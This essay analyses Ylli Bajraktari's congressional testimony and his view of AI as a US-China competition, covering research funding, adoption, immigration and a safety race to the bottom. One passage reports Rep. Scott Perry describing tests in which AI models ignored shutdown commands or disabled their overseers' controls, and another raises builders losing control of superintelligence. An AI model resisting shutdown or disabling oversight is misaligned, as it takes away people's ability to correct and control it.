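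He had made his suggestion about Five Eyes when Pete Sessions, a Republican, asked how to prevent more Chinese intrusions like Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two large hacking campaigns against American networks. Bajraktari said the National Institute of Standards and Technology was well placed to set standards. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department had given the institute's AI Safety Institute a new mission and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bajraktari called the change "a step forward" because the center would now work on standards for the government's use of AI. He also wanted the center to examine the risks of open models from China, and he wanted the United States to go on the offensive against hackers. Schneier disagreed about allies. He thought the country had its own problems and solutions and did not need an international standard.

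Byron Donalds, a Republican, asked how to speed up the use of advanced nuclear reactors to power data centres. He meant small fission reactors, which split atoms as today's nuclear power stations do. Bajraktari talked mainly about fusion, which joins atoms and is one of SCSP's specialities. He cited the progress of private companies and the 2022 experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California. The fusion reaction there released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the whole facility used far more electricity than the reaction released. No fusion plant was supplying power to the grid in 2025, so fusion could not help with the data centres that companies were then building. Bajraktari did say that fusion would not be enough alone and the country should pursue several kinds of energy.

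Bajraktari gave his most aggressive answer to Tim Burchett, a Republican who asked how the United States could stay dominant in AI. He wanted the country to out-innovate China, work with allies to spread American platforms to the rest of the world, and "find ways to slow down China" so that China could not deploy its capabilities or use them against the United States. He did not ask for China to be slowed down in either prepared statement. He also did not say how to do it, though export controls on chips are the obvious method. Another witness, almost certainly Schneier, then called the arms race "an overblown metaphor". The transcript attributes the remark to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, but Thierer had already answered and had spoken of an "AI war".

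Bajraktari also answered questions about the government's own use of AI. When Nancy Mace, who was chairing, asked for the one thing he would do at once, he said he would let federal employees use "any models at any jobs", from writing memos to logistics. But he told William Timmons, who wanted AI to check who was eligible for benefits, that agencies first had to upgrade their platforms, update their policies and retrain their people. When John McGuire asked for a yes or no on whether the government was losing money by not using AI, Bajraktari said it was "more complicated", because AI needs modern computer systems.

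Scott Perry, a Republican, described tests in which AI models had ignored shutdown commands or disabled their overseers' controls. He asked how Congress could encourage the use of such models in nuclear and national security before anyone had fixed this. Linda Miller, who runs a fraud-detection company, answered. Nobody asked Bajraktari the question, so the hearing doesn't show what he thinks about it.

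Marjorie Taylor Greene asked him about regulation indirectly. The House had just passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and she asked each witness whether they supported federalism. Bajraktari said that his background did not equip him to answer. Greene unfairly took that as a no, but his reply also left the committee without his opinion on the biggest AI policy dispute of that month. Less than four weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

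### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| Subject | 2023 written statement | 2025 oral statement |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | $32 billion, non-defence | $32 billion "over time", non-defence |
| NAIRR | Establish and fund it | Make it permanent in law |
| Immigration | Higher H-1B cap | No green card cap for top talent |
| Education and work | Classroom guidelines; commission on the future of work | AI literacy at every level |
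| White House council | Yes, chaired by the vice president | Yes, and to push adoption |
| Office of Global Competition Analysis | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Procurement | Not mentioned | Overhaul it |
| Alliances | Mentioned, but no request | Strengthen them |
| Regulation | By sector, perhaps a central authority later | Not mentioned |

The change on immigration is larger than it looks because an H-1B visa is temporary and depends on an employer, while a green card lets its holder stay permanently and change jobs freely. Green cards are the better tool for keeping the best people.

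Adding procurement made sense because the hearing was about how the government uses AI. Bajraktari gave no details, but another witness, Bhavin Shah, described a process that many start-ups could not survive. Shah said his company Moveworks, which sells AI assistants, had spent three and a half years and more than $8.5 million on reaching "ready" status under FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud software.

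Bajraktari's omission of regulation reflects what he chose to stress before a Republican committee, and is little evidence that he had given up on it. He had five minutes to speak and had filed longer written testimony, and the hearing was about using AI. The political setting had also changed since 2023, when Schumer asked for ideas about governing AI. Mace opened the 2025 hearing by praising the repeal of President Biden's AI order.

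### Where the requests stand

Of the main requests, the $32 billion has had the most prominent support and is among the furthest from being met. Schumer and the other three senators who had run the forums endorsed it as an annual target in May 2024. Congress did not provide the money, and Bajraktari asked for it again a year later. NSCAI had wanted spending to reach that level by fiscal 2026, which ended this September. The National Science Foundation, a leading funder of academic computer science, has a total budget of only about $9 billion a year.

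NAIRR has made more progress. The foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with computing power from agencies and companies, so Bajraktari went from asking Congress to create the resource to asking it to make the resource permanent. The White House's July 2025 AI plan also supported continuing it.

The Technology Competitiveness Council still did not exist when Bajraktari testified in June 2025, more than four years after NSCAI proposed it. President Trump had instead appointed a special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. An adviser can coordinate policy, but the post lacks the permanent staff he wanted and may not outlast the president who created it.

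Immigration policy moved away from what Bajraktari had recommended. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, initially for one year. The fee did not change the cap but made the visas far more expensive, especially for start-ups and universities. The administration was closer to Bajraktari's position on education, and had ordered a push for AI teaching in schools in April 2025, before he testified. It was also close to his position on alliances, at least commercially, and in July 2025 it set up a programme to promote exports of American AI systems.

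The clearest progress in 2026 was in adoption. Emil Michael (2026), the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the department had a new AI Acceleration Strategy covering combat, intelligence and office work. He presented GenAI.mil, the department's official AI platform, as one of its quickest successes. This is close to what Bajraktari had asked Mace for, but Michael was praising his own department, and giving staff access to AI is only the start of the deep adoption Bajraktari had in mind. There is also no good reason to credit Bajraktari with this progress, because the White House had already told civilian agencies to speed up their use of AI in April 2025, two months before he testified.

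## Why does he treat AI as a national competition, and does the argument hold?

Bajraktari treats AI as a national competition because he thinks the technology will become as basic as electricity, that the country that uses it most will gain power over the others, and that China intends to be that country. He makes a strong case for adopting AI widely but a weaker one for treating the whole subject as a single race, because some of the dangers would hurt both countries no matter which was ahead.

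### Where the idea comes from

In *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, a sponsored feature from around the 2024 election, Bajraktari traced his career to 1999, when he saw American forces lead NATO's campaign against Serbian forces in Kosovo. He called it his first encounter with American power "used for good" and said he joined the Defense Department to give something back.

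Bajraktari also took from his Pentagon years a theory about why parity is dangerous. Manea (2025), in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari*, asked him why American planners had feared parity with their rivals in precision missiles. Bajraktari answered that the United States fights "away games". It has to move forces across oceans and work from bases near the enemy, so an opponent with equally good missiles may gamble on a quick victory before the Americans can respond.

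That is a good argument about missiles in the western Pacific, and it probably applies to military AI, but it applies less easily to AI in hospitals or schools. Chinese planners could also reverse it and argue that if parity tempts one side to attack, a large American lead is dangerous for China.

Bajraktari told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that Robert Work wanted competition in SCSP's name because in a competition "you either win or lose". Much of Bajraktari's disagreement with his critics is about whether that is true of AI.

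### The argument in his own words

Bajraktari compared AI to electricity well before he did so in Congress. In 2024 he told podcast host Tammy Haddad that the economy, education and the armed forces would come to depend on AI, which would end up "in the background like electricity".

In the sponsored feature, he said that "innovation power", a term he credited to Schmidt, increasingly defines a nation's strength, and that whoever wins the technology competition "will set the global rules".

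He also pointed to China, which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and had picked "national AI champions" from among its companies. He used 5G as a warning. Huawei, with state subsidies, sold its equipment to countries that had few alternatives while the United States, he said, "closed our eyes for several years". He didn't want the country to "get 5G'd" again. He overstated the case when he said most of the world used Chinese-built 5G, since Ericsson and Nokia together outsold Huawei outside China. But no American company was a major supplier.

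He concluded that the United States had to reorganise itself as it had in the Cold War and after 9/11. He wanted government, companies and universities to work together, with more public money for research. He also wanted a ban on TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and fewer gaps in export controls. If the controls hurt American chip companies, he said, the government should buy the unsold chips and give them to universities. In 2025 he told Congress that the country should also find ways to slow China down.

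He has wanted to work with allies throughout, but his emphasis has moved from shared rules to shared technology. In April 2023 he argued in an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, that Europe and the United States should enforce AI regulatory frameworks together. In October 2025 he told Manea that the armed forces didn't need to discover "the next technological revolution" and should move from "inventing" to "fielding". A year later, at a Harvard forum, he called for a "common technology stack" with allies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A stack is the chips, cloud services, models and applications that AI runs on.

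He has also come to see the race as closer. When Haddad asked in 2024 whether the United States was ahead, he said "Absolutely". In a January 2025 remark collected by Improve the News, he said China was "rapidly catching up". At Harvard he said the United States still led on the most advanced models but that the race was increasingly "neck and neck". Jake Sullivan, at the same event, put the American lead at about six months.

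### Does adoption matter more than invention?

The history of electricity supports Bajraktari's argument better than his anecdote does. He told Haddad that electric light put New York's lamplighters out of work in about five years, but it took decades. The city had electric street lights from 1880, and lamplighters were still tending gas lamps there when they went on strike in 1907.

Factories were also slow to adopt electricity. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor. Replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor had achieved much less. If AI works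 the same way, a country that reorganises its offices and armed forces around it could gain more than the country with the best model.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reached a similar conclusion by studying several industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). At a meeting in Shanghai organised by the EU SME Centre (2025), he argued that China is strong in innovation but has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that new technology spreads too slowly through its economy. Bajraktari had told Congress that slow adoption was America's main disadvantage, but if Ding is right, China has the same disadvantage, perhaps to a greater degree.

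Chinese officials are trying to fix this. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an SCSP newsletter, reports that the government's "AI+" initiative aims to get adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Because phones count as devices, China could get close to these targets without much change in how its companies work. Still, the targets fit what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April. Chan (2026) said Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Bajraktari and the Chinese government seem to share this priority.

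The electricity comparison fails if AI speeds up its own development, since electricity didn't design better power stations. If a model can do the research that produces the next model, a lead of a few months could grow, and its owner might gain a decisive advantage before most companies had adopted AI. Some Chinese developers are interested in this even if policymakers are not. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Bajraktari predicted in the sponsored feature that the "first sparks" of AGI's impact would probably come during the presidency that began in January 2025. Relying on that forecast weakens his comparison with electricity.

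His claim that the leading adopter will write the rules is also doubtful. The United States was one of the first countries to adopt electricity widely, but most of the world uses about 230 volts rather than the American 120. Countries tend to follow the standards of whoever sells them equipment or whose market they need. Huawei gained influence through exports, not through the number of Chinese people with 5G phones. Bajraktari's plan for a technology stack shared with allies therefore seems more likely to give the United States influence over the rules than adoption at home.

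### How much of this is a Chinese plan?

China's 2030 goal is real, and Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, says it comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. But Lin also calls the competition between AI companies inside China "brutal", which doesn't sound like a handful of champions carrying out instructions. DeepSeek, whose models shocked American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and was not one of the original champions.

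Chinese officials don't all want the same thing either. Lee describes security agencies that worry about the Communist Party's control of information and economic agencies that want fast adoption, though all of them answer to the Party. Bajraktari told Haddad that the Party could get any company's algorithm "within a minute". Even if that is nearly true, the Party could take the technology and still lack a plan that works.

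At Harvard he described a "Chinese playbook" in which China acquires a technology, builds it at scale and sells it cheaply around the world. He said China sometimes steals the technology and sometimes uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He gave 5G, drones and solar panels as examples and said that "industry after industry has been crushed". Solar panels are good evidence for him, because Chinese companies now dominate every main stage of production. However, their rise hurt foreign manufacturers while benefiting everyone who wanted cheap solar power.

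He said China's rapid release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fits the playbook. It does on price, but a foreign government that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel with China, whereas a phone network needs Huawei's spare parts and updates. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Restricting them would make Chinese models less attractive abroad, but countries that still chose them would depend more on Chinese companies.

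### One race or several?

In June 2025, the same month Bajraktari testified, the former Pentagon AI official Mark Beall told the House committee on China that the United States was in two races. He wanted it to win the first, the familiar contest for commercial and military advantage. The second was towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he warned that nobody might win it because the builders could lose control of it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to shape the world's AI technology, and a race to the bottom.

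Bajraktari's argument holds up well for familiar competition between countries. It applies much less to superintelligence, where the main question is whether anyone can control the system, and a country's level of adoption hardly matters.

His own comparisons also don't fit Work's idea that you either win or lose. He told Haddad that AI belongs in a class with electricity and nuclear weapons. A country benefits from electricity even if its neighbours have just as much, so falling behind is harmful but bearable. Relative strength matters far more with nuclear weapons, but a war would have ruined both superpowers, and they ended up negotiating limits.

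### The safety objection

Sullivan told the Harvard audience that perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which both countries are so intent on winning that neither takes the necessary safety measures. This can happen even if both governments are sensible and neither wants an accident.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that when only one country cuts safety testing, it gains a lead worth 10 points and its rival loses 10. Each country that cuts testing also adds a 5% chance of an accident in which both countries lose 100 points, an expected loss of 5 points each. The American result comes first in each pair.

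| Illustration only | China tests fully | China cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **United States tests fully** | 0, 0 | −15, +5 |
| **United States cuts testing** | +5, −15 | −10, −10 |

Whatever China does, the United States comes out 5 points better by cutting testing. It gets +5 instead of 0 if China tests, and −10 instead of −15 if China doesn't. The same is true for China, so both cut testing, neither gains a lead, and both end up at −10 when they could have had 0 if both had tested.

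The outcome depends on the size of the risk. Each government weighs the 10 points against its own expected loss and ignores the equal loss it causes the other. If cutting tests added more than a 10% chance of an accident, even a purely selfish government would keep testing. Governments are therefore most likely to fall into the trap when a risk is serious but too small, or too poorly understood, to frighten either government on its own. Real governments also make this choice repeatedly and can respond to each other, which makes cooperation easier if each can check what the other is doing.

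The usual reply is that a country with a six-month lead can spend two months on testing and still be ahead. Bajraktari puts more emphasis on influence. In the sponsored feature, he wanted the United States and its allies to create "a democratic framework" for developing and using technology, as an alternative to China's proposals. This argument has some merit, because whoever builds the most capable models will often find their dangers first and can write the first tests for them. He also told Haddad that universities with government-bought chips could test models and establish "the right and left limits" on what the models can do. He compared this to government and university laboratories' work on nuclear safety.

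Bajraktari's Senate statement gives him another good reply, that safety is a competitive advantage. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* explains how it might be one. Western publics often see AI as a threat, so widespread use will depend on trust, which requires rigorous safety evaluation and protection for workers. If adoption decides the contest, as Bajraktari believes, cutting tests gains a country less than the 10 points in the table, and possibly nothing.

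But a lead only helps with safety if somebody uses it to make AI safer. Bajraktari said the 2022 chips law would provide a lead only "for a short period of time". American companies also race each other, so the leading one can't pause without risking its own position, even if the country is ahead. In September 2026, several American AI leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, renewed calls to slow down, and Amodei proposed a coordinated approach. According to Lee, President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

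Nobody knows whether China would slow down too. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, called the common belief that it wouldn't "complete BS". Events since then have given him little support. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's idea as "fearmongering", and Sullivan doesn't think China is ready for an agreement on pace. But rejecting an American executive's proposal is easy, and doing so doesn't show how Chinese leaders would respond if the United States actually slowed down.

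### Can the United States seek both dominance and common rules?

Bajraktari is right that China wants to shape the rules. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese diplomatic campaign that reached a United Nations meeting in May. In July, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that President Xi Jinping had called for a global effort on AI governance and objected to the "overstretching" of national security. By then, 29 countries had joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its American-led counterpart, Pax Silica, aims to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals.

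A country can seek dominance and still agree to common rules. In 1963, during an arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy in which the United States would seek a geopolitical advantage while building the technology to verify possible agreements. Sullivan has also supported both aims. In 2022 he told SCSP's summit that the country needed as large a lead as possible, and in 2026 he said it would not get through this period without diplomacy with China.

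Chinese officials will suspect that a safety rule is a trick if its American supporters also want to slow China down, as Bajraktari told Congress he wanted to do. Verification helps because it lets each side check the other without trusting it. Agreement also looks more likely on reporting accidents, which would benefit both countries, than on whose technology other countries should buy.

### His position in 2026

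Bajraktari's remarks at Harvard on 5 October are clear about China's methods and the need for allies. The Harvard Crimson's short report attributes the comments on safety, chip exports and the pace of development to Sullivan, and does not show whether Bajraktari agreed with them.

The same caution applies to Lee's newsletter, because Bajraktari wrote a one-sentence introduction but the analysis is Lee's. The newsletter came out the week after Xi's September visit to Washington. The two governments had just agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

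His earlier comments on advanced AI are more revealing, though he may have changed his mind since. When asked about AI's greatest risks in the sponsored feature, he named job disruption, disinformation and damage to public trust. He told Haddad in March 2024 that people would work with AI as a co-pilot for about three years, after which the systems would "probably be in the lead" and people would set priorities from the background. He presented this shift, which on his timetable would begin in early 2027, as progress.

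He described a similar change in warfare to Manea in 2025, with humans "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they would develop "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. A supervisor who can step in is arguably still involved, so an agreement in those words could permit the kind of warfare Bajraktari described.
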